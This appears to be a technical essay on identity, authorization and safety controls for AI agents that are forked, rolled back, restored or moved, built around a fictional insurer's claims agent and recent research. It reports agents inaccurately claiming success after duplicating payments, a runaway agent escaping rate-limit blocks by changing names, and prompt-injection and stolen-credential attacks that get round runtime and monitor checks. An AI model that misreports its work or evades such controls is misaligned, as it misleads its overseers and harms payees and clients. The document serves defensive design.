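*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets copies share a single approval. Each copied tool call gets a new ID but stays linked to the action it refers to, and all calls for that action use one authorization record. The manager doesn't have to approve the same purchase again, and two copies can't get it approved twice. The record also guards against reusing a consumed approval after a rollback. This method requires more of the platform,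 which must reliably record which calls refer to the same action. Zheng and colleagues prove that those links can't be recovered from the calls and approvals alone. Dropping the permission is safer for a platform without such a record.

Zhang tested Agent libOS on 33 scripted tasks. It performed 119 actions, none of them unauthorised, and wrongly refused no permitted actions. A simple wrapper that passed tool calls straight through performed 20 unauthorised actions out of 29. When Zhang switched off only the narrowing of permissions at forks, one action out of 120 was unauthorised, and one task failed its safety check. The narrowing therefore made a difference in only one task, which is weak evidence about forking. Zhang also ran 12 workflows with a real model, and all of them passed the safety checks, but they tested restarts and follow-up instructions rather than copies working side by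 side.

The new process identities exist only inside the runtime. An outside service that receives the host's credential may still treat copies A and B as one client, so Norwick would also need to enrol each copy with the authorization server. Zhang also warns that Agent libOS is not a full sandbox. If Norwick let an agent run programs through a shell, those programs could bypass the runtime's checks and read a key file.

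### Which copy keeps the original's name?

Chan and colleagues recommend treating branches as separate instances, because they can behave independently after the split. In their example, a company copies the inputs of instance A to start instance C for a different user. C's identifier can link to A so C's user can find out about any incidents involving A. The company may have to withhold some of this information to protect A's user.

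Incidents in one branch can also be relevant to another. If the original had read the hostile invoice before the fork, both of Norwick's copies would have its text in their context, even if only copy B had acted on it so far. An investigator who finds a fault in copy B should follow the link to the common ancestor and then check copy A. Chan and colleagues raise this possibility but leave open how far the search should go.

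If the original agent keeps running and the platform starts one copy beside it, the original should keep the name "motor-claims-58213" and the copy should get a new one. The bank and the garage have recorded the original's name, so their records will still lead to the right agent. The original also needs a new key, because the snapshot contains the old one. McGuinness's separation of identifiers from keys lets the agent change its key without changing its name.

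If the original stops and two copies start from its snapshot, neither copy has a better claim to the name. Giving it to copy A would suggest that A alone continued the morning's work, although B has the same memory of it. It seems better to retire the name at the fork and give both copies new names linked to it. "Motor-claims-58213" would then refer to the work before the fork. But a garage replying to the old name would need a way to reach one of the new agents.

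If Norwick gave copy A the old name back after the claims manager chose its offer, the records would be harder to follow, because A's work during the comparison would appear under one name and everything before and after it under another.

The choice of name matters less if the links are reliable. Chan and colleagues note that one could equally define a branch to include all the history it shares with its ancestor, and an investigator with the links would have the same relevant information. Norwick therefore needs to record the time of every fork, so that an investigator can tell which log entries describe shared history and which belong to one copy.

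### Detecting two holders of one credential

Enrolment covers the copies a platform makes itself. If somebody steals a snapshot and starts it elsewhere, the platform has no record of the copy, and a service has to detect from the requests it receives that two parties are using one credential. Engineers in other fields have developed ways to detect this, mostly for devices.

A rising counter is one of the simplest ways to detect a copied credential. *A Security and Usability Analysis of Local Attacks Against FIDO2* (2023) explains how security keys use one for website logins. The key raises its counter at each login and sends the new value, and the website stores the highest value it has received. Suppose an agent's counter stands at 40 when a thief copies it. The thief sends 41 and 42. When the real agent then sends 41, the value is lower than the stored 42, which indicates that a copy exists.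 The service can't tell which of the two is the copy, and if the real agent has already finished, the copy goes undetected. An agent that sends several requests at once could also cause false alarms, because they may arrive out of order.

Message histories can also help a service detect copies. *Defending Against Attack on the Cloned* (2024) summarises research on detecting cloned devices in the messaging system Signal, including a method that attaches a record of earlier messages to each new one. If agents attached a record of earlier requests to each new request, two copies would soon send histories that match up to the point of copying and differ afterwards. A service would have to store more data for each agent, and copies that used different services would go undetected unless those services compared records.

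OAuth has a limited way to detect copied refresh tokens. An authorization server can replace the refresh token each time a client uses it. If two copies of an agent hold the same token, the first to use it gets a replacement, and the second presents a token that is no longer valid. The server can respond by cancelling access for both. Agents that run for a few minutes on a single access token would never trigger this check.

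Other methods look at where or how often a credential is used. Elastic's *Agent Spoofing* describes a rule for monitoring programs, which it calls "agents", that runs every five minutes and raises an alert when several computers use the same agent ID. A similar rule for AI agents would miss two copies on one computer and might raise an alert when a platform moves an agent to another machine. *Replication Attack Mitigations for Static and Mobile WSN* (2011) discusses a method for sensor networks that treats unusually heavy use of a key as a sign of copying and has high rates of both missed copies and false alarms. Applied to AI agents, this method would raise a false alarm if a single photo reader got stuck in a loop and kept using its key.

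*No Forking Way* (2023) presents CloneBuster, which detects copies of a program in Intel's SGX, a protected area of a processor. Each program signals its presence through the processor's cache, so another copy on the same machine can detect it without trusting the operating system. CloneBuster counts any two running programs with the same code as clones. Norwick runs many photo readers with identical code on purpose, so CloneBuster would flag them all. It also couldn't find a stolen copy on another machine.

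A service or platform that detects two holders of the same credential has to decide what to do with them. Qualys' *Duplicate Agent ID detection and automatic re-provisioning* describes a system that gives the duplicate a new ID and transfers its scan results. This works well for monitoring software that an administrator accidentally copied as part of a machine image, but it would give a valid identity to a thief running a stolen snapshot. The attester can distinguish these cases if it keeps a record of forks. If the record shows a fork, both copies can enrol again. Otherwise, the authorization server should cancel every token tied to the key, and the platform should enrol only the instance it can find on its own machines.

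## What goes wrong when an agent is rolled back and run again?

Suppose a claims manager approves a $500 payment to the garage before the 10:00 checkpoint, and the main agent on the car-door claim orders the payment after it. At 11:00, the engineer rolls the agent back to the checkpoint. The agent's restored memory contains the approval but not the payment, so it reasonably orders the payment again. The rollback doesn't undo the first payment, so the bank pays the garage twice.

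### Why the bank pays twice

Many services recognise a retry by its request ID, but this works only if the sender reuses the ID. A restored agent often doesn't, because its model writes the request again and may make up a new ID. If the agent created the original ID after the checkpoint, the rollback has erased it from the agent's state. Turning off the model's random sampling doesn't guarantee an identical request, because small rounding differences between runs can change the output.

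*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the coding agent Claude Code, running on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. The agent used simulated services, including a bank that checked transfers for repeated IDs. All ten runs restored from a checkpoint duplicated an action, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. The experiment shows that rollback can cause duplicates, but not how often it does so in ordinary use, because the samples were small, they came from one model, and each checkpoint came just before an irreversible action.

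The researchers also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of related problems in all of them, including resent emails and repeated charges. OpenHands and Vercel AI had one report each and LangGraph had at least eight, though a widely used framework will attract more reports. None of the 12 guarantees that an action happens exactly once. In its documentation for the Agent Development Kit (ADK), Google warns developers that resuming a workflow may run a tool more than once and tells them to add their own checks for actions such as purchases.

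Some duplicate payments may be deliberate. A company that both receives an agent's payments and supplies one of its tools could profit from a failure that leads to a rollback, because the agent might then pay it again. Each payment would look normal in the bank's records because it would have its own reference number.

### Approvals that return after use

The restored agent also has the manager's approval again. If that approval is a single-use token, the agent's memory shows it as unused. A service that checks only the token's signature will accept it, because the signature is still valid.

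Zheng and colleagues tried this twice with a service that kept no record of used tokens, and it accepted the spent approval both times. A service that kept a record always refused it. Two attempts are very few, but the result follows from what each service checks. The approval may also work for a different target. In one example, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and after a rollback the same token permits the deletion of another's. They also cite a bug report for HashiCorp Vault, a widely used program for storing secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a snapshot.

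Recording which tokens have been used is still not enough if the agent can get a new token for the same approval. Norwick's authorization server might find the manager's approval on file and issue one. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, therefore record the use of the approval itself. Their record contains the user, the exact action and its target, the event in which the user confirmed it, and the number of times the agent may perform it. For one payment, it works as follows:

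1. The issuer creates one record for the approval. If the agent asks again, it gets the existing record rather than a new permission.
2. Before the agent contacts the bank, the system marks the permission as in use and assigns a request ID.
3. The bank pays and returns a receipt with that ID, and the system marks the permission as spent.
4. If the agent fails between steps 2 and 3, the system retries with the same request ID.

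Xu and colleagues tested three families of models on 282 high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes, in 10,152 runs. The agents often repeated a request in a form that had the same effect. Systems that tracked only individual tokens could issue new tokens for these repeats, but a lasting record of the approval prevented this. An ordinary server-side ledger worked as well as the researchers' own token format, so the protection comes from keeping the record.

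The bank must still honour the request ID, or a retry after a lost receipt could pay twice. The ledger must also stay outside the checkpoint. If Norwick kept it on the agent's disk, restoring a full snapshot would reset the approval to "unused".

Rollback can also make a legitimate agent appear to be using a stolen token. An agent restored to a time before the authorization server replaced its refresh token would present the old one, and a server that checks for copied tokens might cancel its access.

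### Can the agent check before it acts again?

An agent could ask the bank whether it has already paid. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well agents do this after an error or timeout, in 25,930 simulated runs with nine recent models. When the action had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked first. When the request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing and sent a second request before the first took effect.

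Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem unless there is a known limit on how long a request can remain in progress. Waiting before checking helps only partly when delays vary widely. In one test with delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour led to the correct result in 84% of runs, which took an average of 50 simulated minutes each. Software that automatically attached request IDs led to the correct result in 94% of runs and took an average of 1.5 simulated minutes.

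These agents had an advantage over a restored one because they remembered making the first request. Norwick's agent has no such memory, so it has no particular reason to check. Norwick also can't rely on the agent to notice the duplicate afterwards, because in 90% of Li's runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

Request IDs prevented duplicates much better than checking did. When every action that needed a request ID could have one, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original ID caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without an ID or changed the ID for the retry.

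Letting the model choose the ID is risky. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) told models that a request had timed out and that they could safely retry it with its original ID. They also showed the models a second, invalid ID. When they labelled the invalid ID "Candidate recovery key", OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the correct ID in only 10 of 40 cases. When they labelled it "Alternative key string", the model used the correct ID in 39. Two other models in the same family were correct every time, but the test covered only four software tasks.

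The software around the model can compute the ID instead. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) derives it from the agent's identifier, the type of action, the content of the request and a time window. This suits a retry a few seconds later, but after a rollback the platform may give the restored agent a new identifier, the model may reword the request, or the time window may have ended. Any one of these changes produces a new ID, and the bank pays again.

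### How five systems fail after a restore

Rollback can cause failures other than duplicate payments. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems and found three kinds of checkpoint. The first saves what the agent framework manages, such as the conversation and workflow progress. The second saves the project files the agent is working on. The third saves the whole computing environment, including running programs and their memory.

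Wu and colleagues describe five ways in which a correctly restored checkpoint can still lead to a failure:

- The checkpoint omits part of the agent's own state. At Norwick, the agent's task list might return to 10:00 while its draft letters stay as they were at 11:00.
- The checkpoint includes the relevant parts, but they come from different moments. The agent may remember checking a corrected estimate when the restored file is the uncorrected one.
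- Something outside has changed. The agent may go back to using a list of approved garages that includes one Norwick has since dropped.
- The agent takes a different path the second time but relies on an approval or test result from the first.
- The agent loses its record of an outside action, such as the payment to the garage.

To measure these failures, they ran 347 tasks from two sets of benchmarks on each of five systems, 1,735 runs in all. In each run they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint and repeated the work that followed it. The table gives the share of each system's runs that had a failure.

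| System | What it saves | State missing | Parts from different moments | Outside change | Different path | Outside action forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Framework state | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | Framework state | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | Project files | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | Project files | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | Whole environment | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |

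Saving the whole environment eliminated the first two failures, but a rerun in E2B could still take a different path or encounter changes outside the saved environment. Hermes and Cline often left the files and the conversation at different points because they can restore files without restoring the whole conversation.

Wu and colleagues counted any difference that could make the task fail or change its outcome. This is a broad test, so the percentages don't measure how often rollback causes harm. They also caution against ranking the systems, because each creates checkpoints at different times. E2B has no automatic schedule, so the researchers chose to save after every tool call. Still, many of the failures may be exploitable. The researchers picked 30 and built a working attack for each, assuming that the agent followed malicious instructions.

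The low figures in the last column don't mean that Norwick's risk is low. Most of the benchmark tasks used local files, databases or simulated settings, so few agents took actions in the outside world that they could forget after a rollback. An insurer's agents take such actions every day when they make payments and send letters.

### Would a better checkpoint solve the problem?

Saving a checkpoint immediately after each payment doesn't reliably prevent duplicates, because the agent can fail between the payment and the save and restart with no record of having paid. If it records the payment first, a failure between the two steps leaves a record of a payment that was never made. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows and caused a failure between the two steps every time. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the action came first and in 93 when the record came first. These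 rates don't measure how often such failures occur naturally, but they show that the systems' own recovery features rarely handle them.

Another approach is to restore the outside services too. *Planarian* includes the affected state of remote services in its checkpoints, even if a service has no checkpoint feature. This could help when an agent has changed a database entry that nobody else has used. It is much less likely to help with an email that someone has read or money that the garage has already spent.

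Restoring an agent to an earlier state can be inappropriate, even when the software permits it, if other people have since made commitments. *DART* (2026) distinguishes between a rollback that a framework can perform and one that is still valid given what has happened since. Its tests on LangGraph confirmed that the two can differ. If the garage ordered a new door after receiving Norwick's payment, restoring the agent to 10:00 wouldn't cancel the order.

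Sometimes an operator needs to repair every decision that followed from one bad piece of information. For example, one claims assessor saved the false note about a garage to Norwick's shared store, and it misled 50 other assessors. Rolling back the first assessor would correct none of their decisions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any kind of rollback. For most of the systems it covers, an operator has no defined list of decisions to repair.

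### Checking a rollback before allowing it

Zheng and colleagues propose a defence, ACRFence, that would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible action. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the log. If the request meant the same as an earlier one, ACRFence would return the earlier result without repeating the action. If it differed in an important way, such as having a different recipient, ACRFence would block it until someone explicitly started a new branch. ACRFence would also warn an agent that was about to reuse a spent credential. The researchers tested the failures but didn't build this defence, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request or be manipulated by an attack.

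In August 2026, Zheng and colleagues proposed an exact checker that uses fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. In their main example, an agent is buying one laptop for a school. It reserves the budget, saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval and authorises payment to supplier R. It then restores the checkpoint to compare supplier L with R, and asks to merge that branch into the purchase. The restored workspace has no record of the approval or the payment, so a system that relied on it could ask for approval again or pay both suppliers.

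The school's policy allows only two complete sequences:

```
reserve budget → approve → pay L → ship
reserve budget → approve → pay R → ship
```

The runtime's record, which the agent can't alter, already contains the budget reservation, the approval and the payment to R. When the restored branch asks for approval again, the runtime links the request to the original approval, as it does for copies. Paying L is a different action, so it would need a new authorisation, which the policy doesn't allow after R has been paid. The runtime must therefore reject a merge that requires the purchase from L.

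For each requested fork, restore or merge, the checker follows these steps:

1. It uses the runtime's record to work out which calls would remain and which outcomes the task still requires.
2. It lists every order in which those calls could finish the task and discards any order that breaks the policy.
3. It discards any order that could leave a required outcome with no permitted way to finish. Because each removal can affect other orders, it repeats this step until nothing changes.
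4. If no order remains, it rejects the request and returns a proof that other software can check. Otherwise, the remaining orders become the rules for the agent's next calls.

Step 3 matters because two plans can each be safe even when there is no safe way to keep both available. Suppose a software team needs to keep both a normal and an emergency release possible. The normal plan requires approval before deployment, while the emergency plan requires the agent to deploy first and file a report afterwards. If the agent deploys first, it can no longer complete the normal plan in the right order, but if the runtime forbids deploying first, the emergency plan becomes impossible. The checker therefore rejects a request to combine them.

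The agent can't get around a rejection by quietly dropping one of the outcomes. If the school still wants the option of buying from R, only the school can authorise removing it. The checker's result also applies only to the record it checked, so the runtime has to check again if another tool call goes through before the change takes effect.

Zheng and colleagues used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to prove that the core checker accepts a change exactly when a safe way to continue exists. The proof covers finite workflows and six operations: forking into alternatives or parallel branches, restoring a checkpoint in place of the current branch or beside it, and merging by choosing one branch or joining both. It also shows that the guarantee survives any finite series of later calls. The researchers proved some more general results on paper, including that the checker can't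 always give the right answer if it lacks any one of four kinds of information:

- the workflow and its required outcomes
- which calls refer to the same action
- earlier authorisations and progress
- which rules apply to a call made during the change

The software passed 19 tests written for the paper, which covered all six operations, and 62 tests of supporting components. It took at most 54 milliseconds to accept a change in cases with up to 128 possible outcomes. But the number of possible sequences can grow quickly. Six calls that can happen in any order have 720, and ten have more than 3.6 million.

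The guarantee depends on every tool call going through the runtime, because an agent with its own login to the bank could bypass the checker. The runtime must also protect its record and complete each update fully or not at all, even during a crash. Somebody must register the workflow, the policy and the tools in advance. The tests exercised the checker itself, so they don't show how well people could register these for a real agent whose plans change as it works.

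### Why records need branch and action identifiers

Norwick's log correctly attributes both garage payments to "motor-claims-58213", but it doesn't show whether the second was a retry, a repeat after a rollback or a separate payment for other work. Giving the restored agent a new instance identifier wouldn't show this either, because the second payment would then look like a request from an unrelated agent.

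Two more identifiers would make the difference clear. A branch identifier changes whenever the platform rolls back or forks an agent, and shows which version of its history the agent was working from. An action identifier names one intended action, such as paying the garage for the door, and stays the same however many times an agent attempts it. A good record for the car-door claim could look like this:

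| What the agent does | Branch | Action | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders $500 for the door | 1 | pay-door | The bank pays |
| Retries after a lost reply | 1 | pay-door | The bank returns the first result |
| Orders $500 again after the rollback | 2 | pay-door | The bank returns the first result |
| Orders $650 for the same repair after the rollback | 2 | pay-door | The bank refuses, and the manager decides whether to correct the payment |
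| Orders $200 for a hire car | 2 | pay-hire-car | The bank pays if there is a separate approval |

All five requests come from the same instance. The bank needs only the action identifier to prevent the duplicate payment, because it can use it as the request ID. Li notes that the payment company Stripe already returns the original charge when a request ID is reused with the same details, and rejects the request when the details differ. An investigator also needs the branch identifier to understand why the agent ordered the same payment twice. The agent placed the second order on branch 2, where it had no memory of the first. If it had placed both orders on branch 1, it would have been ignoring something it had already done.

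ACRFence's proposed log includes identifiers for the branch and for the thread, which is the agent's continuing line of work. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) goes further by giving a rolled-back agent a new identity with a new sequence number, even if its code hasn't changed. The new identity doesn't restore permissions the agent has already used. If an agent had a budget of $1,000 and spent $500 before the rollback, its restored version could have at most $500. The paper's prototype made the expected decision in all 64 scripted tests, but it doesn't verify who is making a request.

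The hardest part is deciding whether two requests are the same action. If the model writes "front door repair" the first time and "replace left door panel" the second, software that compares the text will treat them as two actions. ACRFence uses a second language model, which might recognise that they are the same but could also merge two separate payments that Norwick owes. Xu and colleagues convert each request to a standard form designed for the tool and reject any request whose meaning is unclear. For payments, Norwick could avoid most of the guesswork by creating the action identifier when the manager approves the payment, before the model writes any request.

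The rollback must not erase the identifier or its history. Norwick could keep both in the proxy that already holds its agents' credentials outside their checkpoints, and the proxy could attach the right identifier to each request. Copies that run at the same time would need to share this history, or each copy could make the payment. The bank must also keep the identifier long enough to recognize a repeated request. In Liu and colleagues' simulated services, the protection lasts 24 hours, so an agent that Norwick rolled back by a week could still pay twice unless the proxy kept its own record.

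## Is a paused, resumed or moved agent still the same agent?

When the missing photograph arrives the next morning, Norwick's platform restores the car-door claim's main agent from disk, on a different machine and with a new key. The bank and the garage have to decide whether to treat it as the agent they dealt with the day before. Their decision determines whether it gets its permissions back, whether the previous day's limits and blocks still apply to it, and whether one record covers both days.

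### State, key and record

Three things can connect yesterday's agent with today's. The running state is its context, memory and unfinished work. Control of the key lets it prove that it is the party that obtained a token. The attester's record connects its identifier with what the platform knows about it, such as when it started and which claim it handles. They usually continue together, but they can also come apart:

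| What happens | Running state | Key | Attester's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform moves the agent to another machine and gives it a new key | Continues | Changes | Continues |
| The agent crashes, and the platform starts an empty process with the old key and identifier | Lost | Continues | Continues |
| Norwick moves the agent, with its memory and key, to another company's platform | Continues | Continues | Starts again under a new attester |
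| A thief uses the agent's key from another program | Missing | Works for the thief | Doesn't show the theft |

After the crash, the agent would give the garage a correct name and a valid signature but have no memory of the repair. After the move to another company, the agent would keep all its memory, but a garage that trusted only the old attester would have no evidence that it had.

Researchers define an agent's continuity in different ways. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines a lasting agent by its identity, its memory and its executable body. The agent can move from a laptop to a server, or resume a task in different software, if it has saved its work to lasting storage and somebody with the authority approves the successor. A conversation transcript held by the model's provider isn't enough. *SoulAuth* (2026), an identity system for people and long-lived agents, can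 record that events before and after a move belong to one identity, but it doesn't determine whether the agent is still "the same mind".

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, argues that investigators can avoid the question by tracing a signed action to a key and then to the person who delegated the authority. That may settle who is responsible for yesterday's payment, but the bank still has to decide whether the agent running this morning should be able to make another one.

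### The precedent of virtual machines

Operators of virtual machines faced a similar problem years before AI agents. Microsoft's generation ID, described earlier as a sign of copying, also changes when a machine may have returned to an earlier state. Microsoft's *Virtual machine generation identifier* calls this a "time shift event" and recommends that programs store the ID and check whether it has changed before a time-sensitive step, such as committing data to a database.

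According to Brooker and colleagues, Microsoft changes the number when someone restores, copies or clones a machine or recovers it from a backup. It also changes the number after some failovers, in which a standby takes over from a failed machine. The number stays the same after a reboot, a pause and resume, or a live migration, which moves a running machine to another host. VMware's *Which vSphere Operation Impacts Windows VM-Generation ID?* gives a similar list for the company's own software, except that failovers never change the number.

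These rules make more sense as a warning that part of the machine's history may now exist twice or happen again than as a way to track its running state. A reboot clears the machine's memory, but the disk carries on from where it was and the number stays the same. Returning to a snapshot changes the number even when it restores the memory exactly, and the machine may then repeat work it has already done or rely on data that other machines have since updated. QEMU's *Virtual Machine Generation ID Device* gives examples of how an operating system can respond to a changed number, such as marking its copies of shared databases as out of date and restarting its random number generator.

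Brooker and colleagues point out that the generation number is not the machine's identity. A machine restored from a snapshot is for practical purposes the one that was saved, as long as the system can be sure that nobody will clone it. Microsoft's rule would still give it a new generation number. A platform therefore needs a name that can stay the same and a separate number that changes when a repeat is possible. For agents, the branch identifier discussed under rollback can serve as that number.

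### When a restored agent keeps its name

Under this condition, the car-door agent in the Norwick case is the same agent in the morning only if nothing else can ever resume from the saved file. This is hard to guarantee. A nightly backup may copy the file, or an engineer may keep it for testing. Two schedulers might also each start the agent in response to the new photograph.

Norwick can more easily guarantee that only one resumed agent gets credentials under the old name:

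1. Before saving the agent, the platform removes its key and tokens from memory.
2. The platform marks the agent as paused and records a fingerprint of the saved file.
3. In the morning, it checks the fingerprint, so that an older checkpoint can't pass as the paused agent.
4. The attester changes the mark from "paused" to "running", which can succeed only once, and vouches for the agent's new key.
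5. Any later start from the same file gets a new identifier or no credentials at all.

A stray copy could still exist, but it couldn't reach the bank as "motor-claims-58213". If the agent crashed at noon and Norwick restored it from the morning's file, it could repeat work it had done since that file was saved, so it would need a new branch identifier.

Chan and colleagues consider a chatbot session that a company saves and a user later reloads. They tentatively recommend keeping the original ID, because earlier incidents and context can help explain how the reloaded session behaves. The company can instead assign a new ID that links to the original, which gives access to the same information.

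These options have different effects on a service that sees the identifier but can't follow the link. If the garage has blocked "motor-claims-58213" for sending malformed requests, a reloaded agent with the same name stays blocked, while one with a new name gets through. But if reloaded agents keep the old name and a user reloads the same session twice, two agents will share it. The company can't know at the first reload whether there will be another.

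Norwick should keep the name after an overnight pause, where the platform controls the restart and allows only one. A new name linked to the old one is safer where users can reload a saved session as often as they like.

### How sess-9f2c changes its key and keeps its name

Alice's assistant, sess-9f2c, shows how an agent can keep its name without keeping its key. In McGuinness's worked example, the platform moves it to another machine in the middle of a session:

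1. The platform gives sess-9f2c a new key on the new machine.
2. The attester signs a fresh assertion with the old identifier and a fingerprint of the new key.
3. The authorization server issues a new access token that names sess-9f2c and works only with the new key.
4. The project tracker recognises the name and continues to apply the same limits, policies and audit trail.

McGuinness forbids both the attester and the authorization server to derive the identifier from a key, on the principle that "keys are binding material, not identity". An identifier derived from the key would change with every new key. Platforms replace keys during routine moves and security maintenance, and each time the tracker's log would record one agent disappearing and an apparently unrelated one starting work. An investigator also couldn't learn anything about the session from such an identifier, although it would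 be simpler because nobody would have to assign it. A service that wants to follow a particular key can already do so, because the token contains the key's fingerprint.

Key-derived names would also weaken rate limits. Suppose the tracker allows each agent 100 requests an hour and sess-9f2c has made 90 before it moves. It has ten left because it keeps its assigned name, but a name derived from its key would change in the move and give it another 100. A runaway agent could escape a block in the same way.

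The agent's old refresh token stops working because it requires the old key. McGuinness considered letting the agent use it with the new key, since the attester can confirm that the instance is the same. McGuinness rejected this for the current version because anyone who controlled the attester could then use stolen refresh tokens. The agent must instead either exchange an access token that is still valid or get a fresh grant, which may mean sending Alice back to a login page.

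Repeated exchanges could also make the actor chain too long. Under the base draft's rules, each exchange adds the requesting agent to the chain, so after one move the token would apparently list sess-9f2c as acting for itself. Authorization servers must limit the length of these chains, and an agent that moved often enough would reach the limit. A fresh grant avoids this.

If Norwick keeps its agents' keys in a proxy outside their environments, as suggested earlier for copies, an agent can move without changing its key, and its refresh token will still work. If the key changes, the platform has to stop the old process and destroy the old key, or the move will create a copy.

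The refresh token also can't pass to a replacement. If sess-9f2c ends and the platform starts another instance to finish the job, McGuinness requires the new instance to get its own tokens, so that the actor named in a series of refreshed tokens never changes. To continue the session, the platform has to use other means, such as giving the replacement the saved notes and a fresh grant.

Under this design, a service relies on the attester's word that the agent on the new machine is the old one.

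### Using the key as the identity

A service can avoid that dependence if the key itself is the identity. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes this design for an agent on a public blockchain. Only the holder of the agent's secret key can authorise its next step, so anyone can check, without asking a platform, that the same key authorised yesterday's and today's steps.

A matching signature doesn't always prove that the agent is the same, because in practice the key may belong to the platform. If Norwick holds the key, it can replace the agent with a completely different one and the signatures will still match. Using a key also makes the agent harder to move, since the key has to move with it or remain reachable from the new machine.

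*InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for agents that work across organisations, shows how a design can move away from this position. It treats the private key as the root of an agent's identity, but when the key changes, the agent gets a replacement certificate with the same identity details, so the certificates provide the continuity. Agents that move would need something similar, because the protocol's strongest protection keeps the key inside secure hardware, and an agent that moved elsewhere would have to leave the key behind.

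### Proving continuity with a witnessed log

IETF's *The Agent Record* (2026), an August draft, describes a public history for each agent that nobody can quietly rewrite, including the company that runs the agent. It works as follows:

1. A registry adds each event to the agent's log with a hash of the previous event, so a change to an old entry breaks the chain.
2. At regular intervals, every five minutes in the existing system, the registry signs a summary of the whole log.
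3. An independent witness checks that the new summary only adds to the last one it saw, signs it, and publishes its signature where the registry can't change it.
4. A service checks the agent's record against a registry or witness key that it obtained separately.

The log records every key an agent adopts, replaces or revokes, so a service can follow the agent from one key to the next. It must also record who holds each key, for example the agent, its platform or a hardware module. A reader can then tell whether the signatures are evidence about the agent or only about its platform.

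The log can cover part of the running state too. Before the overnight pause, the car-door agent could record a hash (the draft calls it a seal) of its memory. In the morning, Norwick or the garage could compute the hash again from the saved memory, and a match would show that nobody had changed it. A match wouldn't show that the memory is accurate, so the false garage note that misled 50 of Norwick's assessors would still pass this check.

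A verifier could also use seals to detect a rollback, but only by comparing the agent's memory with the latest seal, because the restored memory would still match an older one.

The design is less mature than its detail suggests. One registry uses it for more than 600 agents, but when the draft came out, nobody outside the project had built a verifier from it alone. The project's target is two such verifiers. Two outside reviewers each found a serious flaw within a day. In both cases, the project's software checked a signature with a key taken from the record under test, so a forger could have supplied both the key and the signature. The August version requires verifiers to label such a result "unanchored", meaning it shows only that the record is internally consistent.

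A witnessed log would add work with little benefit for Norwick's photo readers, which run for seconds. It is more useful for an agent that serves strangers for years, when those strangers need to trust its history without trusting its owner.

### When a key is lost, stolen or copied

In McGuinness's scheme, an agent that loses its key loses only the tokens that required that key, because the attester vouches for a new key under the old name. If the key is the identity, nobody can authorise the agent's next step after the loss unless the designers provided another way. The Agent Record lets an agent recover only if its log listed a recovery authority before the loss, such as an offline key or a group of key holders. Otherwise the registry must not connect the old identity to a new key. If an administrator restores the agent anyway, the log must record this as an administrative decision, not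 as cryptographic proof of continuity.

This strictness protects an agent's history from a persuasive impostor who claims to have lost the key. It would be a poor fit for an insurer's claims agent, because a missing recovery key shouldn't delay a policyholder's payment.

When an agent's key is stolen, none of the three designs can distinguish the thief's signatures from the agent's in the period before the key is revoked. According to the IETF draft, this period can be shortened but not eliminated. The draft's log establishes when the key was revoked, so a service can reject every later signature from it, and the thief can't insert events into the earlier history. In McGuinness's scheme, the attester stops vouching for the stolen key, and the agent continues under the same name with a new key.

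Key theft does the most damage when the key is the agent's identity, because a thief who takes over the host computer has then taken over the agent. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* describes how to derive a new key from the old one, but a thief who has the old key can do the same. Recovery would require new randomness and a separate authority that the thief can't use, for example a recovery key chosen when the agent was created.

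Copying causes a different problem when an agent's key is its identity, because two copies with the same key count as the same agent. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* leaves open whether to prevent this or accept it as a form of reproduction. McGuinness requires running copies to have different identifiers, while the Agent Record has no explicit rule for copies. If two copies of the car-door agent used the same key, their actions would appear in one log as the work of one agent. Their memories would soon differ, so a seal made by one copy wouldn't match the other's memory, and a verifier might mistake this for tampering.

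### Agents that outlive their authorisation

An agent can stay the same in all these respects and still lose its authority. Suppose a claims manager at Norwick authorises an agent to handle an injury claim that will take eight months, then leaves the company in the third month. The agent has the same memory, key and name, but the person who approved its work can no longer supervise it. Norwick needs to decide in advance whether the agent's credentials will expire, transfer to someone else or require fresh approval in such a case.

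If the agent's permissions expire on the manager's last day, the agent can't make payments unsupervised, but the injured person's weekly payments may stop without anyone noticing. If the permissions transfer automatically, the payments continue, but another manager becomes responsible for permissions he or she has never reviewed. Requiring the new manager to approve the permissions makes him or her look at them first, but it takes time.

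The token format limits these choices. In McGuinness's base draft, a refreshed token takes its user from the original grant, so an agent that kept refreshing its token would continue to act in the departed manager's name. The agent needs a new grant to name the new manager. If it were transferred without new authorisation, the log would still name the old one.

A combination seems best for an agent that moves money. For a week after the manager leaves, Norwick could let the agent keep reading the file and making payments that were already approved, but block new payments. Within that week, the new manager would either approve the remaining work or close the agent down. An agent that only sorts incoming letters could reasonably pass to the new manager, if Norwick had granted its permissions to the department rather than to one person.

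The agent should keep its identifier through the handover, because its history on the claim still matters. Chan and colleagues define an instance partly by its *initial* user, so under their definition a new supervisor doesn't create a new instance. Norwick should add the new approval to the agent's record, with the time it took effect.

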